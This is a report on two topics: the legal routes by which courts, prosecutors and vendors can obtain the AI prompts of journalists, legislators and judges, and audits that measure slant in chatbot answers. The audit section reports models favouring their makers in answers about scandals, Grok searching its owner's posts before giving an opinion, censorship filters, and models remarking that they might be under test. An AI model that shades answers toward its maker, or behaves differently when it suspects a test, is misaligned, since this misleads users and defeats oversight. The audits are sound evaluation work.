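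## Legal records on who can obtain an overseer's prompts

Court records are the best evidence of who can read an overseer's prompts, because people who want someone else's AI conversations often have to justify the request to a judge.

Suppose a reporter receives a leaked contract between a port authority and a shipping company. She uploads it to a chatbot and asks for a summary. She then asks whether clause 14 lets the company bill for work it never did, and which of the authority's directors used to work for the company. Finally, she asks for help with questions she plans to send by noon on Friday. Anyone who read a log of these chats would learn her target, her theory and roughly when the story would appear. They might also be able to identify her source from the uploaded file, if only six people had that version of the contract.

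Logs also become more revealing as the products improve. Pfefferkorn (2026), a legal researcher at Stanford, points out that as a model can remember more about a user, it becomes more useful, but the company's record of the user's life also becomes more complete.

No company or government under investigation is publicly known to have obtained the prompts an overseer was using to investigate it. But an AI vendor has asked a court for the prompts of staff at a newspaper it supplies, and US prosecutors have secretly collected senators' phone records and sought those of reporters.

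Vendors' staff may be able to read an overseer's prompts under the contract, litigants, prosecutors and foreign governments can use the law to obtain them, and hackers can steal them. In the Salt Typhoon hacks, China reportedly intercepted the communications of particular senators and senior staff, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2025). The hackers got in through telephone companies, which carry the Senate's calls along with the public's. An AI vendor that stores prompts from Congress, courts and newsrooms would be a similarly attractive target.

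### The newspaper whose vendor wanted its prompts

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Two weeks earlier, it had given its staff access to ChatExplorer, an internal tool that sent their prompts to OpenAI's models through the API. In July 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court for every prompt and answer in the tool's logs. They argued that the logs would show journalists using the models in creative and useful ways, which would support their defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

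Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, refused to make the newspaper hand over its ChatExplorer logs (Wang, 2025, *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs*). She held that the lawsuit concerns what OpenAI did with the newspaper's articles, so what the newspaper's staff did with OpenAI's models does not matter. Nobody disputed that the staff used the models, and the Times had already handed over its policies and training materials on the subject.

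She added that the request would have been disproportionate even if the logs had been relevant. The Times said its lawyers would have to check each of more than 80,000 entries for legal advice and confidential reporting. At one minute per entry, the review would take about 1,333 hours, or 11 weeks for two lawyers working 60 hours a week, and would cost about $1 million at $750 an hour.

The ruling favored the Times but gives other newsrooms limited protection. The Times had invoked the reporter's privilege, which shields confidential sources and unpublished material to a degree that varies from court to court. Wang did not have to decide how far the privilege covers prompts. Someone suing a newspaper for libel could argue much more strongly that a reporter's prompts are relevant, because they could show how the disputed article came about.

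David Bodney, a lawyer who has defended news organisations for more than 40 years, makes a similar distinction in the Howard Center's *Could journalists’ AI prompts be subpoenaed?*. He thinks a reporter has a better chance of protecting prompts in a lawsuit between other people than as a defendant in a libel case. He calls a reporter's prompts "a roadmap into the reportorial process". Their wording could also suggest bias or malice, and a jury may find a note written at the time more persuasive than testimony given two years later.

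Bodney warns that a newsroom that destroys prompts just before publication, after a threatening letter from the subject of the story, will look as if it has something to hide. He advises a consistent policy and notes that prompts can also help a reporter by showing that she was fair.

OpenAI later tried to have Wang's ruling reversed. MediaPost's *OpenAI Imbroglio* describes the dispute as unresolved. It reports that 512 employees had used ChatExplorer and that the Times had turned over some logs, but only a small part of what OpenAI wanted. It does not describe what those logs contain, so it is unclear whether any concern the Times's reporting on OpenAI.

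OpenAI went to court to get ChatExplorer's prompts, even though they had all passed through its own API. It may have deleted its copies, or its contract may have barred it from using them in the lawsuit. Either way, the Times had more protection than the technology alone would have given it.

The Times also lost about five months of its own copies of the logs because an employee thought the system kept them for a year, when it kept them for only 90 days. It then began storing logs for ten years on Amazon's cloud. So a newsroom that negotiates strict terms with its AI vendor can still leave a full set of prompts with another technology company it covers.

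### Twenty million other people's conversations

In the same lawsuit, the newspapers wanted OpenAI's records of ChatGPT's answers to users. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations, about 250 times as many entries as the Times had in ChatExplorer. OpenAI had offered to search for the conversations that involved the newspapers' work and hand over only those. Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of answers ChatGPT gave before OpenAI installed a filter to stop it from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

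OpenAI accused the newspapers of hypocrisy because they had resisted handing over their own logs, partly on the grounds that staff might have "entered sensitive information into their prompts", according to an OpenAI filing quoted in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*. OpenAI added that its users had no part in the case and no chance to object. The complaint has some merit, but OpenAI's logs are more relevant, because any answers in which ChatGPT reproduced the newspapers' articles would be direct evidence of copying.

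An overseer could lose its privacy in this way without being involved in the lawsuit. The sample of 20 million conversations may well include some from reporters or congressional aides who used personal accounts. OpenAI has to remove details that identify users, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). This protects the reporter with the port contract less than it protects someone who asked for a recipe, because a reader who knew the contract could probably guess what she was working on.

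### Are conversations with a chatbot confidential?

Courts normally cannot make people reveal what they told their lawyers. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff considered whether this attorney-client privilege covers conversations with a chatbot, apparently the first time a US court had ruled on the question. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was under investigation, Heppner used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the conversations.

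Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, let prosecutors read Heppner's conversations with Claude. He found that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and that the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that the company collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, trained its models on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The policy allowed some disclosures even without a subpoena. Rakoff cited Stein's order for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily share with an AI company.

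Heppner had typed in some of what his lawyers told him, and Rakoff held that he gave up any privilege over it by doing so. An editor who pastes a lawyer's warnings about a risky story into a personal chatbot account could also lose the privilege. A business contract that forbids training and restricts disclosure might change the result, because Rakoff relied heavily on a policy for ordinary users. But he also wrote that legal privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which a better contract cannot create.

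The prosecutors got the documents from Heppner's home, not from Anthropic. If he had run a model on his own computer and kept the same records there, they could have seized those too. Journalists face the same danger. *How subpoenas against journalists threaten press freedom*, published by the Committee to Protect Journalists, an advocacy group, reports that federal agents have searched a Washington Post reporter's home and seized electronic devices.

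In June 2026 a New York state judge reached a more protective result, cancelling a subpoena to OpenAI for a litigant's ChatGPT records (Fischer 2026, *Assini v Hayward*). The case was a dispute between former business partners. One defendant, John Recchio, was representing himself and used ChatGPT to prepare his court papers. His opponents had subpoenaed the prompts, uploads and answers behind those papers, and every conversation that mentioned them or the case.

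Rhonda Fischer relied on a rule that protects material people prepare for a lawsuit. She adopted a Colorado federal court's view that users can reasonably expect some privacy when using an AI tool even though they know a company stores what they type. She did not rely on Heppner's case because it was a criminal case. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* reports that a Texas court had protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations on similar grounds the day before. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) quotes the lawyer for Recchio's opponents, who plan to appeal.

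Rakoff and Fischer disagree about whether people can expect privacy from a chatbot, and neither ruling binds other courts. Even Fischer's approach would protect few overseers. It would cover a newspaper's lawyers preparing its lawsuit against OpenAI, but not a reporter researching a story or an aide writing questions for a hearing. A judge who consulted a chatbot would have to rely on the customary secrecy of judicial deliberations, and no court appears to have decided whether that secrecy covers a vendor's logs.

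### Warrants for prompts

Criminal investigators can seek a user's prompts directly from the AI vendor. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* examines the warrant in detail, and Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as U.S. v. Hoehner, in Maine. The administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and repeated some of the prompts and answers. Investigators then obtained a warrant for information on the person who had typed those prompts, including that person's other conversations, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

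Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited because it sought one user whom the evidence already linked to the sites. But the method, which used a piece of text to find a person, could also be used against journalists. In a leak inquiry, investigators could take a sentence from a secret memo and ask OpenAI for the account of everyone who had pasted it into a prompt. That could identify the reporter, and possibly the source if the source had also used a chatbot.

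Many judges have approved comparable warrants to identify everyone who searched Google for a particular phrase. OpenAI's policy requires investigators to identify the account unambiguously, and Pfefferkorn wonders how the company would apply this rule to a demand matching many users. She also asks whether OpenAI would go to court on behalf of a user who couldn't because a non-disclosure order had kept the demand secret.

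Government requests to OpenAI were still rare when she wrote. The company received 71 in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half, although hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by the time of the warrant. She expected more requests as investigators learned what the company could provide.

Prompts probably have stronger legal protection than phone records in the United States. Prosecutors can usually get call records with a subpoena, which they can issue without a judge's approval. They generally need a warrant for the contents of stored messages, and OpenAI says it supplies prompts and answers in response to one. Courts have not yet settled how the main law on stored communications, which dates from 1986, applies to chatbots.

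### The reporters' phone records

On 8 and 9 July 2026 the New York Times reported that President Trump had stopped using his new Air Force One, a gift from Qatar, because of security concerns. On 10 July the FBI director began a hunt for the paper's sources, which he ran from the White House. That evening agents served subpoenas on three reporters at their homes and tried but failed to serve two more. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporters’ phone records sought in secret DOJ subpoenas* (2026), the Justice Department also subpoenaed phone companies for the five journalists' call and text records. At least three of the phone numbers belonged to the journalists' family members.

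The Times learned of the phone subpoenas about a week after the first ones. One of them, dated 16 July, went to Google with a non-disclosure order. The order rested on the false impression that the investigation was still secret. At a hearing on 23 July, Judge Arun Subramanian told the government that subpoenas to journalists are "the last step". The department asked him to suspend the subpoenas for two weeks. He refused, and the department withdrew them. It can issue them again after trying other ways to find the sources.

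The Times could fight because agents had visited its reporters at home. If the department had approached only Google, under the non-disclosure order, the paper would not have known there was anything to contest. Google also makes Gemini and the newsroom tool Pinpoint. A newsroom would be just as unaware of a secret demand for a reporter's Gemini prompts.

Subpoenas of this kind used to be rare. The Press Freedom Tracker recorded one Justice Department subpoena in Trump's first term and three under President Biden. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted at least ten journalists who had received them since January 2026 in publicly reported cases. These figures exclude demands that are still secret. The government has also withdrawn rules that limited what prosecutors could do in leak investigations.

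### The senators' phone records

In 2023, special counsel Jack Smith subpoenaed Republican lawmakers' phone records from January 2021 as part of Arctic Frost, the investigation into Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 election. Judge James Boasberg ordered the phone companies not to disclose the subpoenas, having found that disclosure might lead people to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses. Senate Republicans made the collection public only in October 2025. They first named eight senators and one House member, and later raised the total to 13 members of Congress, according to The Washington Times (2025).

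These senators were not investigating Smith, and the records showed the calls but not their contents. A closer parallel is a leak investigation in which the Justice Department collected the phone records of Senate staff, including staff of the Judiciary Committee, which oversees the department. Wyden's office wrote that the department had targeted equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

The phone companies' explanations may indicate how an AI vendor would respond to a similar demand. AT&T and Verizon both handed over records, although in November 2025 the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025) complained to Verizon that it had given up his records while AT&T appeared to have refused a similar demand. McAtee (2026), AT&T's general counsel, told a Senate subcommittee that two subpoenas in January 2023 had listed only phone numbers on personal accounts. Thousands of other people shared the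 customers' names, and AT&T's staff did not realise that the two were members of Congress.

Verizon's representative said the law had compelled the company to comply (Miller, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Miller*). He also promised that Verizon would notify lawmakers in future as far as the law allows, and would challenge non-disclosure orders that prevented it from doing so, according to WCBM's *Phone companies grilled over subpoenaed lawmaker records during Jack Smith probe*. Marsha Blackburn, one of the senators whose records Smith had obtained, chaired the subcommittee.

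### What section 6628 does

In 2020, Congress rewrote 2 U.S.C. § 6628, a law on the Senate's electronic services, giving the chamber a defence against prosecutors' demands for data held by outside companies. Under the text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Treatment of electronic services provided by Sergeant at Arms*, a Senate office keeps legal possession of its data when an outside company stores or processes it. The company does not acquire "possession, custody, or control", so prosecutors have little basis for demanding the data from the company.

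Under the law, no court order can bar the provider from telling the Senate office about a demand. If the office or the provider promptly asks, a court must also cancel or modify a demand that would force the provider to disclose Senate data. Scott argued that Boasberg's non-disclosure order broke the notice rule and that Verizon should have used both protections.

The notice rule is weak because it permits a company to warn the Senate but does not require it to. After 2020 the Senate added a notice requirement to its contracts with the major phone companies. Wyden's staff found that the companies had failed to set up a system for giving notice, and one company confirmed that it had handed over Senate data without notice after its contract changed. All three major carriers said they had begun giving notice by May 2025, but AT&T and Verizon did so only for lines that the Senate paid for. This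 excludes the campaign phones that many senators use for official business.

In November 2025 Congress required notice in a provision of the bill that ended a government shutdown. The change also covered senators acting in a personal capacity or through their campaigns. It let senators sue the government for up to $500,000 per violation and applied to past cases. A senator affected by Arctic Frost could probably have claimed $1 million, because the subpoena and the non-disclosure order would have counted as separate violations.

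Most lawmakers had not known the provision was in the bill, and many objected to senators collecting public money. Within days, the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal it. In January 2026 it voted 427 to 0 to attach the repeal to a spending package (Bloomberg Law, *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe*, 2026). The package became law on 3 February. Senator Martin Heinrich, who had sponsored the repeal, called the provision a "cash grab" (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *Heinrich's Repeal of the 'Arctic Frost' Provision Signed into Law*).

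The repeal restored the 2020 text. It removed the payments, along with the duty to give notice and the coverage of personal and campaign accounts, which had much more merit. Congress could have kept those two provisions and dropped only the payments.

### Does it cover AI vendors?

Section 6628 probably covers an AI vendor that serves the Senate, although it does not mention AI and no court appears to have ruled on the question. It applies to companies that provide an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service", and the second term covers storing or processing customers' data on distant computers. A hosted chatbot does both, and the law's definition of Senate data is broad enough to include prompts.

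The rule that courts must cancel a demand is less certain to apply. It covers providers that a Senate office commissions or uses "directly". The law has a separate term for companies whose services reach an office through the Sergeant at Arms, who manages the Senate's technology. The chatbots that the Senate has approved for everyone may be in the second group. If so, a senator could still argue that the vendor does not legally possess the prompts, but could not use the cancellation rule, which is the simplest way to stop the demand.

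Personal accounts are a bigger problem. The law counts an employee or intern as part of a Senate office, so it could cover an aide's official work on a private ChatGPT account. But the subpoenas to AT&T gave only a phone number. One to OpenAI might give only an email address and a common name, so OpenAI would have no reason to connect the account to the Senate.

The House has no equivalent law, although its staff use chatbots too. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the 2025 change covered only senators because the law's scope was limited. The law does not cover the courts either.

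| Who types the prompt | Does § 6628 apply? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Senate aide, approved chatbot | Probably | The duty to cancel a demand may not extend to tools supplied centrally |
| Senate aide, personal account used for official work | Arguably | The vendor may not know that the user works for the Senate |
| House aide | No | The House must rely on constitutional protection for legislative work |
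| Federal judge or clerk | No | Courts have not settled whether the secrecy of deliberations covers a vendor's logs |
| Reporter | No | The reporter's privilege varies from court to court |

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause stops the other branches from questioning members of either chamber about their legislative work. This protection may be stronger than any statute. But a House member has to know about a demand to object to it, and a non-disclosure order can keep the member from learning of it.

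### Parliaments and courts outside the United States

In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off the built-in AI features on the tablets and phones it issues to members and staff. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists writing assistants, summarising tools and virtual assistants among these features. The Parliament's technology department had concluded that it could not guarantee the tools' safety because they send data to the cloud for processing. The department did not report a leak.

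The decision was narrower than a ban on AI, and email and calendars kept working. The Parliament would not name the manufacturers or operating systems involved. It also advised members to check the AI settings on their own phones and not to let AI tools scan work emails or documents. It could only give advice about personal phones, and Wyden's findings suggest that politicians do a lot of their official business on them.

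The US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, or CLOUD Act, also affects overseers outside the United States. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. The act requires a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession, custody or control when it receives a valid demand, whatever country the server is in. If a parliament has Microsoft keep its Copilot prompts on European servers, US authorities can still obtain them with a warrant as long as Microsoft can retrieve them. The parliament could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

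Under the act, American officials still need a warrant to obtain the contents of a foreign parliament's messages, and a judge must find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. The company can also object that the demand conflicts with another country's law, though an American judge would decide whether the objection succeeds. EU data protection rules give the company grounds to object, because they do not treat a foreign court order as sufficient reason to transfer personal data unless an international agreement supports it.

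In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent. He replied under oath that he could not, and added that no such transfer had ever happened.

Warrants require a suspected crime, but that may not reassure the International Criminal Court, because breaking US sanctions is a crime. A US prosecutor who suspected an American of helping the court's sanctioned officials could try to get a warrant for their messages or prompts. The court would argue that its records are immune because it is an international body. There is no public sign that anyone has sought such a warrant.

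The CLOUD Act applies to data in a company's "possession, custody, or control", and under § 6628 the Senate's providers do not acquire possession, custody, or control of the Senate's data. A senator would therefore have a strong objection under American law if a US prosecutor asked Microsoft for the senator's Copilot prompts. The Danish parliament uses the same product but would have no equivalent objection.

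## Audits of what the models say and refuse to say

If a chatbot advises a congressional committee not to call a company's chief executive as a witness, the advice may be sound, but the answer alone won't show whether the chatbot would have said the same about a competitor's chief executive. Researchers look for slant by asking a model the same question many times with one detail changed.

### How an audit works

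In the simplest audit, researchers write two prompts that differ only in a name, run each hundreds of times to allow for random variation, score the answers and compare the averages. Few research teams could read tens of thousands of answers, so a second model, called the judge, usually scores them against written criteria.

If a model's answers are gentler about its maker than about a rival, that is not enough to prove favouritism. Suppose researchers ask a Google model about scandals at Google and at xAI, and score each answer from 1 (harsh) to 5 (gentle). The answers about Google average 3.5 and those about xAI average 2.5. The model could be favouring Google, or Google's scandals could be less serious. If other companies' models average 3.4 and 2.4 on the same stories, the second explanation is much more likely, because those models show the same one-point gap. A clearly smaller gap in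 the other models would point to favouritism.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used this kind of comparison to test whether models protect the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and Hacker News, a technology forum. They then asked 21 models, three from each company, about the stories, using 25 prompts that a user might type, such as whether an article was accurate or whether to change one's dealings with the company. They published their hypotheses and method in advance, which made it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

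### Do models protect their makers?

In the table, a favouritism score of 0 means that a company's models treated that company's scandals the same as other companies' scandals. A score of 1 would mean that the models gave the kindest possible answers about their own company and the harshest possible answers about the others. The last column converts the score to points on the judge's five-point scale.

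| Company | Favouritism score | 95% confidence interval | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

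The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps are small on average, but some individual answers were strikingly protective. DeepSeek V4 Pro was given an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and was asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It answered no and called the allegation an "unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor". Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable, but a legislator's aide might well ask the same question.

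A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models also expressed doubt about whether a story was genuine in 22 per cent of answers about Anthropic, against 9 per cent of answers about other companies. A reporter who uploaded a leaked Anthropic memo could therefore get an unwarranted warning that it might be fake. Some of the stories were too recent to be in the models' training data, but adjusting for this hardly changed the favouritism scores.

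The newest model from each of the four companies scored lowest or tied for lowest. This may be progress, although OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 differed by only 0.001. Newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested and behave differently then.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions whose answers should not depend on which company the user names. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. They ran three wordings of the question 1,000 times for each of six companies. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance 6.5 percentage points lower when the user named Anthropic than when the user named another company. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. Two GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 1.2 points higher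 when the user named Google.

A question about an investment may partly be a question about the company, so the researchers ran a second test. In this one, the company appeared only as a tag on a tweet, and the question concerned progress by any company. Opus 4.7 still answered about 3.2 points more favourably when the tag was Anthropic's.

A third test is closer to what a committee's researchers do. A user with a job offer asked for academic papers on whether interesting work matters more than pay and promotion. When the offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting in 50 per cent of its answers. When the user already worked at Anthropic and might leave, it cited that paper in only 15 per cent. The paper is real and relevant, so a user who saw only one list would have no reason to suspect anything. Fable 5 mentioned a possible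 conflict of interest in about half of its answers about an Anthropic offer, while the other models almost never did.

Both studies found that Claude models favour Anthropic and that Google's models do not favour Google. For OpenAI's models, Finke and Casper found a small effect, while Betley and colleagues mostly found none. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and so were more likely to find Claude's faults.

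*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an older test, used prompts written to provoke bias. The models it tested, from 2023 and 2024, favoured their maker's brand in an average of 29 per cent of answers, from 1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 64 per cent for GPT-4. Direct tests of favouritism are still few, and none of these used the work of a court, legislature or newsroom.

### Where the slant comes from

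Slant in a chatbot's answer can come from training, the system prompt, a filter or the web pages the chatbot finds when it searches. An outsider who sees only the answer can rarely tell which one caused it.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) isolated the effect of the system prompt in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They asked models to match their own name or a rival's with good and bad words. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favoured itself in 90 per cent of its choices against Claude and 98 per cent against Gemini. Through the API, the figures fell to 51 and 53 per cent, close to chance. Adding one line to the system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT restored the bias. When the line falsely identified it as a competitor, GPT-4o favoured the competitor, and its preference for OpenAI shifted to the competitor's maker.

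Matching words is very different from drafting hearing questions, but Lehr and colleagues found smaller effects of the same kind when models rated job candidates and software. Telling the models to be neutral made little difference. The result also makes it hard to predict which company Copilot would favour, because Copilot combines Microsoft's name with OpenAI's models. A parliament would have to test Copilot itself, because testing OpenAI's model through the API could miss a bias that Microsoft's system prompt introduces.

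System prompts can also contain political instructions. In February 2025 Igor Babuschkin, head of engineering at Elon Musk's xAI, acknowledged a change to Grok's system prompt. The change concerned sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation, according to Finke and Casper. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and xAI reversed the change.

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts on X before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and watched it search for what Musk had written about it. He found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and so had looked for the views of the company or its owner, and it rewrote the system prompt to stop this. A model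 can therefore consult its owner's opinions even if nobody told it to. Grok 4.3 later answered "No changes needed" when Finke and Casper gave it a blog post about the episode and asked whether a user should change their dealings with xAI.

Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes of the favouritism they measured. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect it, or accidentally made them favour it, for example by training them on its employees' writing. A model may also have developed the tendency by itself. Anthropic's published principles for Claude could support more than one of these explanations. Under them, Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users, but should be careful not to cause Anthropic legal or reputational harm. Only the companies have the training records that could settle the question.

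A model's bias towards a vendor can also affect what an institution buys. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that models asked to write software often use particular companies' services, such as Google's speech recognition, and rarely use the alternatives. A parliament that used such a model to build its own transcription tool could end up with a new supplier it hadn't chosen.

### Slant by country

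Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had models describe many political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements differed between models from different regions, and also between American models from different companies, particularly on progressive values. The same model's judgements also differed between languages, so a parliament that works in two languages could get two views of the same politician from one product. These differences need not be deliberate, since models are trained on different text.

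In China, the state requires some of the slant in models' answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the restrictions to laws on cybersecurity and online content that make companies filter what they publish. It distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, in which it answers evasively.

DeepSeek has had restrictions both outside and inside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers asked DeepSeek's R1, through the company's API, to comment on 646 sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones. In some cases the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests that a filter had stopped the answer. *R1dacted* (2025) examined censorship in copies of R1 run locally, which would bypass such a filter. Research summarised in *Bilingual Bias in Large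 Language Models* found that this censorship persisted across languages and carried over to other models trained on R1's output. The Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers struggled to remove similar behaviour from Chinese models they built on.

The US government has run its own tests through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

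NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the DeepSeek evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's summaries don't mention a comparable test for narratives that the US government favours. NIST's findings about DeepSeek are still credible because other researchers have found similar behaviour. But a foreign court choosing between American and Chinese models would need both tested for narratives that either government favours.

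The evidence is mixed on whether the language of a question changes a chatbot's answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers three Chinese chatbots and about 30 topics, found nearly identical refusals and official answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. NIST's result for Kimi differs, perhaps because the models differ or because a finished chatbot has filters that a downloaded model lacks. A newsroom that asks in English may still get refusals or official answers.

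More recent figures come from *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with political messaging. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving benign claims but only 18 per cent of those critical of China. For the larger V4 Pro, compliance dropped by 55 points. The drop was less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models. Some of the refusals may have come from the service hosting the model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) does not help settle this because it covers the model's capability and cost but gives no censorship results.

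A model can also favour a state without favouring the company that made it. Finke and Casper found no sign that Alibaba's Qwen models protect Alibaba, although they had few stories about the company. But CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square. A newspaper could reasonably use Qwen to search a local council's accounts but not use it for a story about a Chinese state-owned port operator.

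### Copilot's political filter

American products have political restrictions too, including the Copilot filter that US House staff have run into. The refusal quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer begins, "I can't create content that criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups," and gives tweets attacking Democrats or Republicans as an example. Microsoft probably did not design this restriction just for Congress, since a UK MP ran into a similar one.

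The rule is the same for both parties, but it favours whoever holds office. Suppose two aides are preparing for a hearing with a cabinet secretary. The aide from the president's party asks for a statement praising the secretary's record, and the opposition aide asks for one on the secretary's failures. If Copilot applies its rule literally, only the first aide gets a draft. If the presidency changed parties, the other party's aide would be refused instead.

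The filter's limits are also unclear. A list of contradictions in the secretary's testimony is a form of criticism, but Copilot might treat the request as ordinary research. The refusal does not mention companies, so the filter may not block questions about Microsoft. An aide would have to find the limits by trial and error, and might settle for a milder request that works.

There is a good case for such a filter. House offices may not use public money for campaigning, and attack tweets come close to that. Without the filter, Copilot would write criticism of politicians, and it might be harsher on one party than the other without staff noticing. Staff can still write the criticism themselves or use another approved chatbot.

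A narrower filter could block campaign material and allow criticism of what officials do in office. The House would judge that boundary better than Microsoft would. But the majority party runs the House and could use the rule to hamper the minority, so both parties would need to agree on it.

### How an overseer could test its own tool

Suppose a committee uses a tool supplied by OpenAI and wants to know whether it treats OpenAI more leniently than other companies. Staff write a short allegation in which a former employee says the company told a regulator it had completed a safety test that it never ran. They ask the tool for a yes or no answer on whether the committee should call the chief executive to testify. They run the prompt 200 times each for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, changing only the company name and starting a new conversation for every run.

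The tool's output is yes in 122 of the 200 runs about OpenAI (61 per cent) and in 444 of the 600 runs about the others (74 per cent). If the name made no difference, a 13-point gap would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such tests.

Before running the test, staff can work out how small a gap it could find. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the smallest gap that a test will detect four times out of five is about

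2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here p is the share of yes answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two groups. Setting p at 0.5 gives the most cautious estimate. With 200 runs in one group and 600 in the other, the result is 2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/200 + 1/600)), or about 11 percentage points.

The 13-point gap might still reflect the companies' reputations. To check, staff repeat the test on a model from Mistral, a French company outside the four. That model answers yes in 68 per cent of runs about OpenAI and 75 per cent of runs about the other companies, a gap of 7 points. This leaves 6 points that might be due to bias in the OpenAI tool. Comparing two gaps adds random error, so a 6-point difference is too small for this test to detect reliably.

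| Comparison | Runs per company, per model | Smallest gap the test can usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI against one competitor | 200 | 14 points |
| OpenAI against three competitors together | 200 | 11 points |
| The same, minus the gap in a second vendor's model | 200 | 16 points |
| OpenAI against three competitors together | 1,050 | 5 points |

A score from 1 to 5 would be more sensitive than a yes or no. If scores typically vary by 0.8 of a point between runs, 200 runs per company can detect a gap of about 0.18 between OpenAI and the three competitors. That is enough runs to detect gaps as large as those Finke and Casper measured for xAI and DeepSeek, and just enough for Anthropic's, but too few to detect one as small as OpenAI's. Staff should also vary the allegation, because twenty allegations with ten runs each take no more work than one with 200 and show much more about how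 the tool behaves in general.

Staff need to test the product they use, including its system prompt and filters. Typing in 800 prompts at a minute each would take more than 13 hours, and sending that many nearly identical prompts to a hosted tool could alert the vendor. The model may also react to the test. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Claude models remarked that the user might be testing them.

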